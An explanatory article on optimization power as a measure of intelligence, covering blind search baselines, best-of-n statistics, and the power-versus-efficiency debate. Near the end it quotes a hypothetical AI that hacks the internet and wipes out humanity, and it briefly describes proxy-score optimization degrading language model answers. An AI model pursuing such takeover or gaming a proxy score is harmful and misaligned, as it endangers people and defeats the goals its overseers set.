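# Brute-force search as the zero point for measures of intelligence

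## Measuring optimization in bits, and the problem of effort

Brute-force search tests candidate answers one after another, without any information about where the good ones are, until one works or the searcher gives up. It requires no insight, and it finds better answers the longer it runs. A result that blind effort alone would have produced is therefore poor evidence of intelligence, and a measure of intelligence could reasonably use what such effort would have reached as its zero point.

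Making that idea exact requires a number for what a search achieves. Much of the debate uses optimization power, a measure that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on artificial intelligence (AI), proposed in a series of blog posts in September and October 2008. It depends only on how good an outcome is, regardless of the effort needed to reach it, and the disagreement over zero points grew out of that omission.

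### The basic terms

In *Conservation of Information in Search* (2009), the philosopher William Dembski and the engineer Robert Marks introduce most of the vocabulary of search with a combination lock that has five wheels, each carrying the digits zero to nine. They call the set of 100,000 possible combinations the search space. Trying one combination is an evaluation, or query, the basic unit of search effort.

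To become a search problem, a set of candidates also needs a preference ordering and a measure. The preference ordering ranks the candidates from worst to best. It has only two ranks for the lock, open and shut, but many for a car designer or a chess player. The measure gives each part of the space a weight, which is the probability that a random draw lands there. In a finite space, the simplest measure gives every candidate the same weight, so a single draw has a one in 100,000 chance of opening the lock. Dembski and Marks justify equal weights by Bernoulli's eighteenth-century rule that someone who knows nothing about the possibilities must treat them as equally probable.

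A search is blind if its next candidate does not depend on any knowledge of where good answers lie. A thief who knows nothing about a five-digit lock searches blindly whether he counts up from 00000 or picks combinations at random. Dembski and Marks point out that the order makes no difference, because two failed attempts give no hint about what the third should be. Any eight different combinations have an eight in 100,000 chance of including the right one. A locksmith who listens to the tumblers is not searching blindly, and neither is someone who has learned that all five digits are even.

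Brute-force search is blind search that continues until it finds the target, runs out of candidates or uses up its budget. If it covers the whole space, it is called exhaustive search.

### Optimization power

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, starts from an agent's preference ordering and a measure on the possible outcomes. The calculation takes the outcome that the agent achieved, gathers every outcome that ranks at least as high, adds up their weight, and divides by the weight of the whole space. The resulting fraction, p, is the chance that one random draw does at least as well as the agent did. Optimization power is the base-2 logarithm of its reciprocal:

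optimization power = log₂(1/p) = −log₂(p) bits

If only one draw in a million would equal or beat an outcome, p is 1/1,000,000 and the optimization power is log₂(1,000,000), or 19.9 bits. The entry *Optimization* (2024) in the wiki of LessWrong, the online forum that now hosts Yudkowsky's posts, gives the same example. Opening the five-wheel lock scores log₂(100,000), or 16.6 bits. Each additional bit halves the size of the target. Yudkowsky chose a logarithm because the raw fractions soon become unmanageable. Randomly reordering a book's letters until they formed a play as good as one of Shakespeare's would take far more than a trillion tries.

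The same method works for outcomes that are good but not the best. *A universal score for optimizers* (2018), a post that independently arrived at nearly the same formula, describes a game in which an agent picks a whole number from 1 to 10 and earns that number as its payoff. If the agent picks 8, three of the ten picks (8, 9 and 10) are at least as good, so p is 0.3 and the score is 1.7 bits, compared with 3.3 bits for picking 10.

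The calculation uses only the ranking of outcomes. Moving from the top 10% of outcomes to the top 1% counts as 3.3 bits, and so does moving from the top 1% to the top 0.1%, whatever those moves are worth to the agent. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong objected in *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) that an AI's solution might be ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one yet only slightly better, and that such an AI would be nothing to fear. One reply in the discussion was that this would be a fact about the problem, since further searching cannot gain much where half of all solutions are already close to perfect. That is true, but it also means that bits do not measure benefit. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) sought a measure that used utility functions, which record how much better one outcome is than another, but did not find a satisfactory one.

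Measuring optimization also requires knowing what the agent wanted. An observer who can invent preferences afterwards can claim that any sequence of thirty coin flips was the intended target. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky proposes that an observer should credit a system with goals only if stating those goals, and how powerful the system is, shortens the total description of what it does. Nobody can carry out the calculation exactly for most real problems. Yudkowsky accepted this and offered the definition as an ideal for practical methods to approximate.

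### Why random selection is the base case

A measure in bits compares the result with a reference, which in Yudkowsky's definition is a single random draw. *A universal score for optimizers* describes this comparison as a contest against a bot that picks its action at random. A more capable opponent might seem fairer, since beating a random heap of atoms doesn't make a car impressive.

In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky warned against basing a measure of intelligence on what impresses people, because such a measure already presumes a base level of intelligence. People tend to set zero at whatever they find obvious, so they give no credit for a solution they see without effort, even though a chimpanzee or a snail might never find it. Yudkowsky thought this explained why so many people in 2008 said that AI had made no progress, since machines that fell short of solutions humans found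 obvious appeared to score below zero.

Two days later, in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky (2008) applied the same idea to the search space itself. Some spaces are easier to search than others, but how easy depends on the searcher. Natural selection moves slowly along a smooth slope by small local steps, whereas a human engineer would look at the first and second derivatives and jump ahead. Neither searcher's speed measures how easy the slope inherently is. Yudkowsky took random selection as the base case because, unlike either of them, it makes no use of the slope.

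This choice has a drawback that Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, raised in the discussion under an earlier post, Yudkowsky's *Optimization* (2008). Legg wrote that a tiny target in a gigantic space is trivial to find if a smooth gradient leads to it, while a bigger target in a smaller space can be practically out of reach if the space has little structure or a deceptive structure. A simple hill-climbing program on modest hardware could therefore get a very high score without being a powerful mind in any ordinary sense.

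A reader of *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* illustrated the objection with two tasks. The first is to output ten million bits so that no two neighbours differ. Only two strings qualify, all ones and all zeros, so success counts as 9,999,999 bits of optimization, yet a few lines of code achieve it. The second is to output ten million bits that form an MP3 file of a pleasant song. Vastly more strings qualify, so success counts as fewer bits, but the task is much harder. Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy only because the reader immediately spotted the short program. Someone trying random strings on a tester that reports only pass or fail would find the first task harder, as its higher bit count implies. The reader answered that a tester that gave graded marks would make it easy again. Both are right about the case they describe. The number of bits measures how rare the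 target is, which matches the difficulty of the problem only for a searcher who can see no structure in it.

### The problem of effort

The formula for optimization power includes an outcome, an ordering and a measure, but not the number of evaluations. A locksmith who opens the lock on the third try after listening to the tumblers therefore scores 16.6 bits, the same as a thief who first tries 99,999 wrong combinations.

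In any finite space, an exhaustive search eventually finds the top-ranked candidate, so given enough time, a method that uses no intelligence ties with or beats every other. Tim Tyler, a frequent commenter on the posts, made this point under *Optimization* in September 2008, before Yudkowsky had published the fuller version. He wrote that if evaluations, time and resources are left out, the "best" algorithm is usually an exhaustive search. Four years later, in the discussion of Armstrong's post, he added that exhaustive search gets one score if it runs for ten minutes and another if it runs for ten years. On that reading, an algorithm has no definite score until someone specifies its resources.

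A blind search can gain bits of optimization without trying every candidate. A program that draws a million candidates at random and keeps the best will typically reach about the one-in-a-million level, or about 20 bits, and each doubling of the number of draws adds roughly one bit. *A universal score for optimizers* lists independence from computing power as a property of its formula.

The same post describes a related result in the number-picking game, which it calls a paradox. Suppose the agent plays several rounds, picks 8 every time, and is scored on its total payoff. One round earns 1.7 bits. Over two rounds its total is 16, which 15 of the 100 possible pairs of picks equal or exceed, so the score rises to 2.7 bits, and over three rounds it rises to 3.6. The score grows even though the agent found its answer once and then repeated it. Yudkowsky had noticed something similar in *Measuring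 Optimization Power* with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that defeated the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Its programmers made their effort once, while the machine had to search afresh in every game, so a measure that accounts for effort has to specify whose effort it counts.

### Dividing by the resources used

In the discussion of *Optimization*, Yudkowsky distinguished optimization power from intelligence and did not regard the first as a measure of the second. He took optimization power to be the ability to shape the world, and intelligence to be the efficient use of time, computing power, senses and limbs in doing so. A man who loses his limbs becomes less powerful, but if he can still shape the world as he wishes, he must be very intelligent.

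In the post, Yudkowsky proposed accounting for effort by measuring optimization power as before and then dividing it by the resources used. He was responding to a senior AI researcher who had suggested rating an AI system by its memory, processing power and sensory bandwidth. Yudkowsky thought this counted the resources a system uses as achievements. By late October he had made the idea part of a definition of intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", where "cross-domain" means that the ability extends over many kinds of problem.

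Without a correction for effort, natural selection would look as intelligent as human beings. Evolution has produced organisms that no engineer can match, but it had about 3.85 billion years to do it. Yudkowsky argued in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* that human engineers with that much time and the chance to run 10⁴⁴ experiments would produce things overwhelmingly superior to biology.

Within a week, the economist Robin Hanson had objected that dividing optimization by resources made little sense, and Yudkowsky had largely agreed, calling it "handwaving" and granting that two minds with the same ratio of bits to operations need not be equally well designed. Part of the difficulty is that "total resources" is not a single quantity. If a mind gives up two units of processor time to gain one unit of memory, an observer cannot tell whether memory is worth twice as much or the mind uses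 its processor badly. Market prices would supply an exchange rate, but only by relying on the judgement of whoever sets them, and they are no help in measuring the intelligence of the market economy itself.

Yudkowsky kept an ordering, in which the mind that achieves more with the same resources ranks higher. The ordering is only partial, because it doesn't rank two minds when one achieves more but also uses more resources. This is a safe position, but it gives up the numbers that made counting in bits attractive.

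Designers of AI tests cannot stop there, because they have to publish a score. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which describes a test that puts AI systems into unfamiliar environments, also defines intelligence as efficiency and lists data, time, compute and risk as resources that might be counted. It then reduces them to a single figure, the number of actions a system needs to solve an environment on first contact, and compares that with the human figure. This gives a usable scale, but it does not count the computation between actions.

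An alternative to division is to subtract the number of bits a blind search would have reached with the same effort, called the brute-force baseline here. *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0* (Chis-Ciure and Levin, 2025) makes a similar comparison for living things. It rates an organism by the logarithm of the ratio between the effort a random walk would have used on a problem and the effort the organism used.

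People disagree about whether to count this way. Some hold that only the outcome matters, since an agent that wastes effort will achieve less and so earn fewer bits. Others would credit a mind only with the bits it achieves above the brute-force baseline. Still others doubt that any single zero point will work, because the right reference for a search depends on the problem and on which resources one counts.

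## Why blind search gains one bit each time its effort doubles

The brute-force baseline for n evaluations is roughly log₂ n bits, so a thousand evaluations are worth about ten bits. We can derive this rule by calculating how long a search takes to hit its target, how likely it is to succeed within a budget, or how good its best candidate will be. All three calculations show that each doubling adds one bit, but they use different zero points and fail under different conditions.

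### How long a search takes to hit its target

Suppose that each random draw hits the target with probability p, and that the searcher draws with replacement, so a rejected candidate can come up again. The first draw takes one evaluation. With probability 1 − p it misses, and the searcher is back where they started. The average number of draws, T, therefore satisfies T = 1 + (1 − p)T, which gives T = 1/p. A target of b bits has p = 1/2ᵇ and takes 2ᵇ draws on average, so each additional bit halves p and doubles the average number of draws.

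For the five-wheel lock, random tries with replacement take 100,000 evaluations on average. A thief who never repeats a combination does better. If K of the N candidates are targets, the average number of evaluations without repeats is

(N + 1)/(K + 1)

When all N candidates are listed in the order they are tested, the K targets divide the N − K failures into K + 1 groups: those before the first target, those between neighbouring targets, and those after the last. Nothing makes one group likely to be larger than another, so each contains (N − K)/(K + 1) failures on average. The searcher tests every failure in the first group and then the first target, so the average number of evaluations is (N − K)/(K + 1) + 1 = (N + 1)/(K + 1). For the lock, which has a single target, the average is 50,000.5.

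Avoiding repeats halves the average search for a single target, a gain of one bit. It saves less when there are several targets. With ten working combinations among 100,000, the search takes an average of 10,000 evaluations with repeats and 9,091 without. In both cases, doubling the effort gains one bit. Each extra wheel on a lock makes the search ten times as long and adds 3.3 bits to the target, so a thief with a machine a thousand times faster can open a lock with only three more wheels in the same time.

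Progress is this slow because a failed try rules out only one combination. If the lock showed whether the right number was higher or lower than the one tried, a thief could halve the remaining range each time by trying its middle, and seventeen tries would be enough. That thief would gain about one bit per try, whereas a thief searching blindly has to double the total number of tries to gain each additional bit.

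### The chance of success within a budget

With a fixed budget of Q draws, the probability that every draw misses is (1 − p) multiplied by itself Q times. The chance of at least one hit is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^Q

While pQ is small, the chance of success is very close to pQ, because two hits in the same search are so rare that the separate chances add up. Doubling Q then doubles the chance of success, and its base-2 logarithm rises by one. For a one-in-a-million target, 1,000 draws give a chance of 0.09995% and 2,000 draws give 0.1998%. Dembski and Marks arrive at the same rule, crediting Q blind queries with log₂ Q bits.

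The approximation fails as pQ approaches one. Doubling the number of draws multiplies the chance of success by exactly 1 + (1 − p)^Q, where (1 − p)^Q is the chance that the original Q draws all fail. This factor is almost two when failure is almost certain, and it falls towards one as success becomes likely. For the one-in-a-million target, going from 10,000 to 20,000 draws gains 0.99 bits. Going from one million to two million raises the chance of success from 63% to 86%, a gain of 0.45 bits, and doubling again to four million gains only 0.18 bits.

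A searcher who needs near-certainty should plan for more than the average number of draws. After 1/p draws with replacement, 37% of searches have still found nothing. A 99% chance of success takes about 4.6/p draws, or 2.2 more doublings. Searching the lock without repeats avoids this problem, because the chance of success after Q tries is exactly Q/100,000. Each doubling of Q then gains exactly one bit until no combinations remain.

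### The best of n draws

Most searches have more than two possible ranks, and the searcher draws n candidates and keeps the best, a method called best-of-n. Its expected optimization power is easiest to calculate if we label each candidate with u, the share of the space that is at least as good. If no candidates tie and the space is very large, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, since 10% of draws land in the top 10% and 1% land in the top 1%. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) uses the same device to work out how likely best-of-n is to return each possible answer.

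A draw with label u has an optimization power of −log₂ u bits. Half of all single draws score at least one bit, a quarter score at least two, and an eighth score at least three. This share halves with each additional bit, so the scores follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1/ln 2, or about 1.44 bits.

The best of n draws is then the largest of n exponential scores. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, makes this reduction using a result Alfréd Rényi published in 1953. The reduction works for any measure of quality because converting to exponential scores keeps the candidates in the same order.

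The average of the largest score follows from a picture of n light bulbs whose lifetimes are exponential with an average of one year. Such bulbs do not age, so one that has burned for a year has the same prospects as a new one. While n bulbs are burning, the first failure takes 1/n of a year on average. The remaining n − 1 bulbs are as good as new, so the next failure takes another 1/(n − 1), and the last bulb burns for a full year after all the others have failed. The longest lifetime therefore averages 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. This sum is the n-th harmonic number, H_n. Dividing by ln 2 converts it to bits:

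average optimization power of best-of-n = H_n/ln 2 ≈ log₂ n + 0.83

This gives 10.8 bits for 1,000 draws and 11.8 bits for 2,000. Small searches gain a little less than one bit per doubling. Going from one draw to two adds 0.72 bits, from two to four adds 0.84, and from eight to sixteen adds 0.96.

Individual searches vary around the average, with a standard deviation of about 1.85 bits when n is large. The chance that the best of n draws reaches at least k bits above log₂ n is at most 1/2ᵏ, because each draw has only a 1/(n × 2ᵏ) chance of doing so. A blind search will often exceed log₂ n by two bits, but will exceed it by ten less than once in a thousand attempts. A small margin over the baseline in a single trial is therefore weak evidence of skill.

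### Twice the draws wins two contests in three

The effect of doubling also appears when two blind searchers compete. If one makes n draws, the other makes m, and the best draw wins, each of the n + m draws is equally likely to be the best. The searcher with n draws therefore wins with probability n/(n + m), so a searcher with twice as many draws as its opponent wins two contests out of three. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, a post that applies this model to the length of tasks AI systems can complete, treats the task itself as one of the competitors. In the discussion of the post, the philosopher Toby Ord pictured players putting tickets of their own colour into a hat, from which one ticket is drawn to decide the winner.

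Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, found nearly the same odds in Hex, a game in which two players compete to connect opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 neural networks to play it using AlphaZero, a method in which a program improves by playing against itself. Where extra computing power still improved play, a network trained with twice as much as its opponent won about two thirds of the time. Jones noticed the resemblance to drawing random numbers and suggested that each network might in effect have a pool of strategies proportional to its computing power, with the better pick winning.

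Jones thought the match might be a coincidence, and it is only approximate. The networks gained 500 points on the Elo scale used in chess for each tenfold increase in computing power, which implies a 70% chance of winning with twice the computing power. With random draws, the gain would be 400 points and the chance of winning 67%. Even an exact match would not have shown that the networks were searching blindly, because the odds depend only on how many draws each side makes. They would be the same if both sides drew from a pool of excellent strategies.

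Whether such gains look like diminishing returns depends on the scale. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that an Elo rating is the logarithm of a player's Bradley–Terry strength, and the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds between them. So if each doubling of computing power adds a fixed amount to the rating, it multiplies the strength by a fixed factor. Bits are logarithmic too. In a million-draw search, the second 500,000 draws add only one bit, but that bit halves the share of the space that would beat the result.

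### Where to put the zero

A single random draw is the scale's reference and involves no selection, yet it averages 1.44 bits. The average is positive because no outcome can score below zero and an occasional lucky draw scores many bits. The median single draw scores one bit. The most likely score for the best of n draws is exactly log₂ n, which is zero for one draw.

Research on language models usually describes best-of-n with a different quantity, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For best-of-n, the calculation takes each outcome, asks how many times likelier best-of-n makes it than a single draw would, and averages the logarithm of that ratio over the outcomes that best-of-n actually produces. An outcome with label u becomes n(1 − u)^(n−1) times as likely. The factor n contributes log₂ n bits to the average.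 The other factor is the chance that all the remaining draws are worse, and it takes some of those bits away:

KL divergence of best-of-n = log₂ n − 1.44(n − 1)/n bits

For 1,024 draws this gives 8.56 bits, compared with an average optimization power of 10.83. Papers usually print the formula with natural logarithms, as log n − (n − 1)/n, so dividing their figures by 0.693 converts them to bits. The divergence is zero for a single draw because picking the best of one leaves the distribution unchanged.

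| Bits credited to the best of n draws | n = 1 | n = 1,000 | n = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely optimization power | 0 | 10.0 | 11.0 |
| Median optimization power | 1.0 | 10.5 | 11.5 |
| Average optimization power | 1.4 | 10.8 | 11.8 |
| KL divergence | 0 | 8.5 | 9.5 |

Every row rises by one bit between 1,000 and 2,000 draws, so the choice of row doesn't affect a comparison between two large searches if both use the same row. The choice does matter when measuring bits above baseline. Subtracting log₂ n from a blind searcher's optimization power leaves 0.83 bits on average, although the searcher has no skill. Subtracting H_n/ln 2 instead removes that error. Taking the baseline from the KL formula overstates an agent's margin by about 2.3 bits, which hardly matters if the agent is a hundred bits ahead but could account for most of a three-bit lead.

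### Where the rule stops

The formula for the best of n draws assumes that there is always a better candidate to find and that no two candidates tie. The combination lock breaks the second assumption because all wrong combinations tie. A thief who fails scores zero bits, and one who succeeds scores 16.6. After 1,000 different tries, the thief has a 1% chance of success and an average score of 0.17 bits, far below the 10.8 that the formula gives. Doubling the tries doubles this average instead of adding a bit to it. For a pass-or-fail problem, the one-bit rule describes how small a target the search can expect to hit, and the average score is a poor guide to this.

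Ties also affect the KL divergence. Beirami and colleagues showed that the usual formula for it, widely claimed to be exact, gives only an upper limit. Their example has two equally likely outcomes, one good and one bad. With ten draws, best-of-n returns the bad outcome once in 1,024 times, and the true divergence is 0.99 bits, but the formula gives 2.02. More draws widen the gap, because the true value cannot exceed one bit while the formula's value keeps growing.

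The formula is accurate when the search is unlikely to produce the same answer twice. Beirami and colleagues' condition is that n² times the probability of the most likely answer must be far below one. Mroueh found that the formula is exact if there are infinitely many possible answers and their scores vary continuously, without ties. A language model may come close to this when it writes long answers, but not when it chooses between "yes" and "no".

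A finite space also caps the score. The best of eight distinct outcomes scores three bits, and further searching can't raise that. Even a single draw from such a space averages 1.09 bits instead of 1.44, because it can't produce the rare scores above three bits.

The same ceiling slows a large search near its end. Suppose 100,000 candidates all differ in quality and a searcher tests them without repeats. After half of them, the search has a 50% chance of having found the best one, and a 25% chance of having found the second best but not the best. Testing the other half adds only 0.73 bits on average. A searcher who draws with replacement takes longer, because draws increasingly repeat old candidates. After 100,000 draws, about 37% of the candidates remain untested, and testing all 100,000 takes about 1.2 million draws on average.

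### Bits and value

Because optimization power uses only the ranking of outcomes, the worth of each bit depends on how quality is distributed over the candidates.

If quality follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), the best of 1,000 draws averages about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a million about 4.86. The second search makes a thousand times as many evaluations and gains ten more bits, but its best result averages only 1.6 standard deviations higher. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* explains that these averages have no exact general formula and compares ways to compute them. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives an approximation for samples of up to 100 million, which agrees with both figures to within 0.01.

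| Draws | Average optimization power (bits) | Average quality of the best draw (standard deviations above the mean) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.2 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 7.5 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 10.8 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 20.8 | 4.86 |
| 10,000,000,000 | 34.1 | 6.45 |

The average quality cannot exceed the square root of 2 ln n, so it grows roughly with the square root of the number of bits. A second draw raises it by 0.56 standard deviations. Going from 100 draws to 200 raises it by 0.24, and going from one million to two million raises it by about 0.13, although each of these last two doublings adds about one bit.

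The same limit applies to cleverer methods of selection. Mroueh proved that if extreme scores are no more common than under a normal distribution, the average improvement from any method of choosing answers is at most the standard deviation multiplied by the square root of twice the KL divergence in nats. At the divergence produced by choosing the best of 1,000 draws, the limit is 3.44 standard deviations, and that method already achieves 3.24. Another method might reach the same divergence with far fewer evaluations, but it could not improve the average score much more.

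How much each extra bit improves the result depends on how quality is distributed. If the distribution is exponential, each extra bit adds 0.69 standard deviations however far the search has gone, so the ten bits between a thousand draws and a million add 6.9 standard deviations, compared with 1.6 for a normal distribution. If doubling a value halves the share of candidates that exceed it, each extra bit doubles the value of the result. If half of all solutions are already close to perfect, as in the discussion of *How to measure optimisation power*, every bit after the first adds almost nothing.

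All of these figures assume that the searcher can tell which candidate is best. In practice, the test is often a stand-in for what the searcher wants, such as a model trained to predict human preferences. *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens* stresses that the success of best-of-n depends critically on the quality of this stand-in. In experiments that Mroueh discusses, pushing language models further towards high predicted scores eventually made their answers worse by the standard the scores were meant to represent. The search keeps gaining bits as measured by the stand-in's ranking, even after extra effort has begun to make the results worse.

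## The view that only the outcome counts

Some defenders of optimization power would leave the measure unchanged, because wasted effort already lowers the score. This argument developed in 2012 in the discussion of *How to measure optimisation power*, where Tim Tyler had again raised his objection about exhaustive search.

### The deadline argument

Tyler wrote that exhaustive search wins "with the highest possible score" when there is no time limit. He saw no point in giving a "brain-dead algorithm" the top score and calling that score optimization power.

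Another participant replied that the definition starts from the outcome an agent achieves, and that time affects the outcome. Exhaustive search wins only if it has unlimited time. The participant imagined an AI that will be destroyed in a year unless it produces something. If it relies on exhaustive search, it will have produced nothing by then and will score zero. An AI with too little memory to finish its calculations would also score zero.

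Whether the score falls to zero depends on the problem. A machine that tests a million candidates a second can test about 3.2 × 10¹³ in a year. Its chance of hitting a pass-or-fail target of 100 bits in that time is about one in 40 million billion, so the reply is right in practice. But if the candidates differ in quality and the machine can submit the best one it has found, a year of blind search is worth about 45 bits, so the deadline limits the score but doesn't reduce it to zero.

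*Universal Intelligence* (2007), by Shane Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, handles time in a similar way. It formally defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. It treats intelligence as the effect of abilities such as reasoning and planning, without requiring any particular one. Legg and Hutter noticed that trying a vast number of solutions might eventually work without much intelligence. They saw this as a question of whether an agent must handle a problem at once, after a short period of learning, or only eventually. They let the problem set the constraints and asked how quickly the agent adapts within them. Legg's objection to optimization power, that a tiny target can be easy to hit, was therefore compatible with judging minds by their results.

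The deadline argument is strongest when the competitors have the same machine and the same deadline. Suppose two programs can each make 600 million evaluations. One searches blindly and reaches about 29 bits, while the other uses information about the problem and reaches 39. Since their budgets are equal, the ten-bit gap comes from the method. Subtracting a 29-bit baseline from both scores would change neither the gap nor the ranking, because a correction for effort can change the ranking only if the budgets differ.

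### Ten minutes or ten years

Tyler conceded that his objection was "largely ineffectual", since one can build resource limits into the environment, though he thought they usually belong at least partly to the agent. He still insisted that someone has to specify the limits, because the same search scores differently after ten minutes than after ten years.

At a million evaluations a second, the same brute-force search code scores about 29 bits if it runs for ten minutes and about 48 bits if it runs for ten years. The scores differ by 19 bits because ten years contain about 526,000 ten-minute periods, which amounts to 19 doublings. The ten-minute search would hit a 40-bit target about once in 1,800 attempts, whereas the ten-year search would almost certainly hit it, on average after 13 days.

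| Machines searching blindly | Time | Evaluations | Brute-force baseline (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 minutes | 6.0 × 10⁸ | 29.2 |
| 1,000 | 10 minutes | 6.0 × 10¹¹ | 39.1 |
| 1 | 1 year | 3.2 × 10¹³ | 44.8 |
| 1 | 10 years | 3.2 × 10¹⁴ | 48.2 |
| 526,000 | 10 minutes | 3.2 × 10¹⁴ | 48.2 |

The other participant answered that the score belongs to a particular system, which includes the agent, its code, its hardware and its power supply. The definition fails only for someone who wants to know the optimization power of an algorithm in the abstract. A full description of the system must also include the deadline, because a ten-minute run and a ten-year run can use the same code, hardware and power supply.

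With that addition the measure is well defined, but buying more computers can add bits to a system's score. A search that takes ten years on one machine takes ten minutes on 526,000 of them. Defenders of the measure have accepted this. One wrote that an idiot king has more optimization power than a brilliant peasant, and that a naive search spread across the internet has more than a much better program running on Colossus, the British codebreaking computer of the Second World War.

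In the 2012 discussion, the participant who made the deadline argument answered Legg's example of a simple hill-climbing program in a similar way. The program has immense optimization power as long as nobody interferes, but its power would drop close to zero if competent agents tried to stop it. The score therefore depends on the program's surroundings as well as on the program itself.

Judging a system only by its outcome makes it hard to say where the system ends. A commenter on *Optimization* imagined two identical computers buried on the moon, running the same software. Only one has enough energy within reach to work its way out, so their effects on the future could differ enormously. The commenter asked whether the energy was part of the optimizer, and how much of the universe an observer would have to include before the optimizer's power had a unique value.

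Another commenter pointed out that a person with a workshop, a junkyard and the internet might build a motor vehicle, but on a desert island could build only a litter or perhaps a wooden bicycle. Yudkowsky replied that this was one reason he spoke of "optimization processes" instead of optimizers, since a nuclear power plant takes a whole economy and a history of science to produce. That is a reasonable account of how power plants come about, but it also means that a score based on outcomes may be a poor measure of any one mind that contributed to them.

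### Power and effort

Yudkowsky allowed that the most powerful optimizer might not be the most efficient. In the 2008 comments on his definition, he discussed a recently developed program that played provably correct checkers from the standard starting position. He called it "maximally powerful (if not maximally efficient)" for that game, and considered it irrelevant that the program was deterministic. No rival can improve on perfect play, however the program chooses its moves. A second perfect program that needed a thousandth of the computation would be equally powerful but far more efficient.

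A later commenter on the definition distinguished power from effort. Power is what people observe in other minds when they care about what those minds do to the world but not how they search. Effort is roughly the number of rounds of search multiplied by the work each round takes, and it depends heavily on the search method.

Running a blind search for ten years instead of ten minutes multiplies the effort by 526,000 and raises the power by 19 bits. An observer who knows one of these figures can estimate the other, but with any other method the observer also needs to know how well the method turns effort into results.

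Reporting both power and efficiency avoids having to choose between them. A comment in the discussion of *How to measure optimisation power* quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who proposed two definitions of intelligence. The first measures an agent's ability to achieve goals, giving weight to the goals and environments it is likely to meet. The second adjusts that ability for the computational resources the agent uses.

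### What people mean by "smarter"

Defenders of the unadjusted measure can also appeal to ordinary speech. One commenter on Yudkowsky's definition of intelligence as efficient optimization imagined a supercomputer that thinks as well as a third-grader and a phone that uses a thousandth of the resources to think as well as a second-grader. The commenter argued that people would call the supercomputer more intelligent, because "intelligence" in ordinary English refers to a power, not to efficiency.

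This example is convincing, but in ordinary speech people don't always judge intelligence by the outcome. Another commenter imagined someone telling the village idiot the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. He can now bring about far more than Einstein can, because he can think of actions that would not occur to Einstein, yet nobody would call him more intelligent.

Speed raises a similar difficulty. In a comment on *[SEQ RERUN] Measuring Optimization Power* (MinibearRex, 2012), a repost of the definition, Richard Kennaway asked whether a measure of optimization power should be a rate in bits per second. He then noticed that such a rate would be proportional to clock speed, although a desk calculator does not become intelligent by running a billion times faster. One correct ten-digit answer counts as about 33 bits, and bits from independent problems add up, so the faster calculator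 would score a billion times as many bits per second while still doing only arithmetic.

The supercomputer's extra resources let it think at a higher level, while the calculator's extra speed only gives it more answers of the same kind, and the village idiot's advantage comes from a secret. People seem to ignore the resources needed to reach a level of thinking, but discount success that comes from luck, wealth or sheer speed. Optimization power includes all of these, so ordinary speech only partly supports the outcome view.

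It is also unclear how much ordinary speech should matter. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) compares definitions of intelligence using four tests that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap proposed for replacing an everyday concept with an exact one. The new concept should resemble the old one and be exact, simple and fruitful (useful for stating general laws). Carnap allowed considerable departures from everyday use. The everyday word "fish" once covered whales and seals, and zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept that was more useful to them. A measure of intelligence could likewise depart from what people mean by "smarter" if it did well enough on the other three tests.

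Carnap's work on probability may be a closer parallel. Chen recounts that scholars who criticized each other's definitions of probability were often trying to define different things. Some meant the degree to which evidence confirms a claim, and others meant how often something happens in the long run. People who argue over whether intelligence is power or efficiency may also be trying to define different things, and a good definition of one would not refute a good definition of the other.

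### What an outcome score can predict

The unadjusted measure is most useful to people affected by what a system does. In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky considered someone who says that an AI is merely mechanical and so not really intelligent. If that AI hacks into the internet, builds molecular machines and wipes out humanity, he wrote, "you are still dead". The same is true if the AI found its plan by ten years of brute-force search. Anyone estimating how much harm or good a system could do needs to know what it can achieve with the resources it will have, and subtracting bits for effort would discard relevant information.

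The measure also helps detect optimization. A comment on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* explains the score as how surprised an observer would be by the outcome if they believed no optimizer was at work. If that belief were true, a 48-bit outcome would have had less than one chance in 200 trillion of occurring. Such an outcome is strong evidence that something was searching, if the observer knew beforehand what such a searcher would want.

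Prediction becomes harder once conditions change. Suppose a program reaches 29 bits in ten minutes and its owner wants to know how it would do in ten years. If it searches blindly, it will gain about 19 bits. A hill-climbing program already at the top of a small hill may gain nothing, while a program that learns from its earlier attempts could gain far more. The owner cannot tell from the ten-minute score which kind of program it is.

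The score may not carry over to other problems either. Tyler complained that optimization power is a measure for one problem at a time, although its name suggests a more general ability. Another commenter in the 2012 discussion compared finding a number y that makes x + y equal a given total with finding true-or-false values for variables that make a logical formula true. Both tasks can have the same number of candidate answers and one correct answer, so success earns the same number of bits. But the first takes only a subtraction, whereas no known method solves the second quickly for every formula. A program that could do so could also solve a vast range of other problems.

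The outcome view's largest gap is that it cannot distinguish a good method from a lot of computing power. A score of 39 bits in ten minutes may come from a thousand machines searching blindly, or from one machine with a method that makes each evaluation as useful as a thousand blind ones. Another comment on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* calls Yudkowsky's measure "behaviorist" because it depends on the state an agent reaches, regardless of how it got there. The commenter imagined two buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one that produces a taco. Both are equally easy to press, but pressing the first scores vastly more bits.

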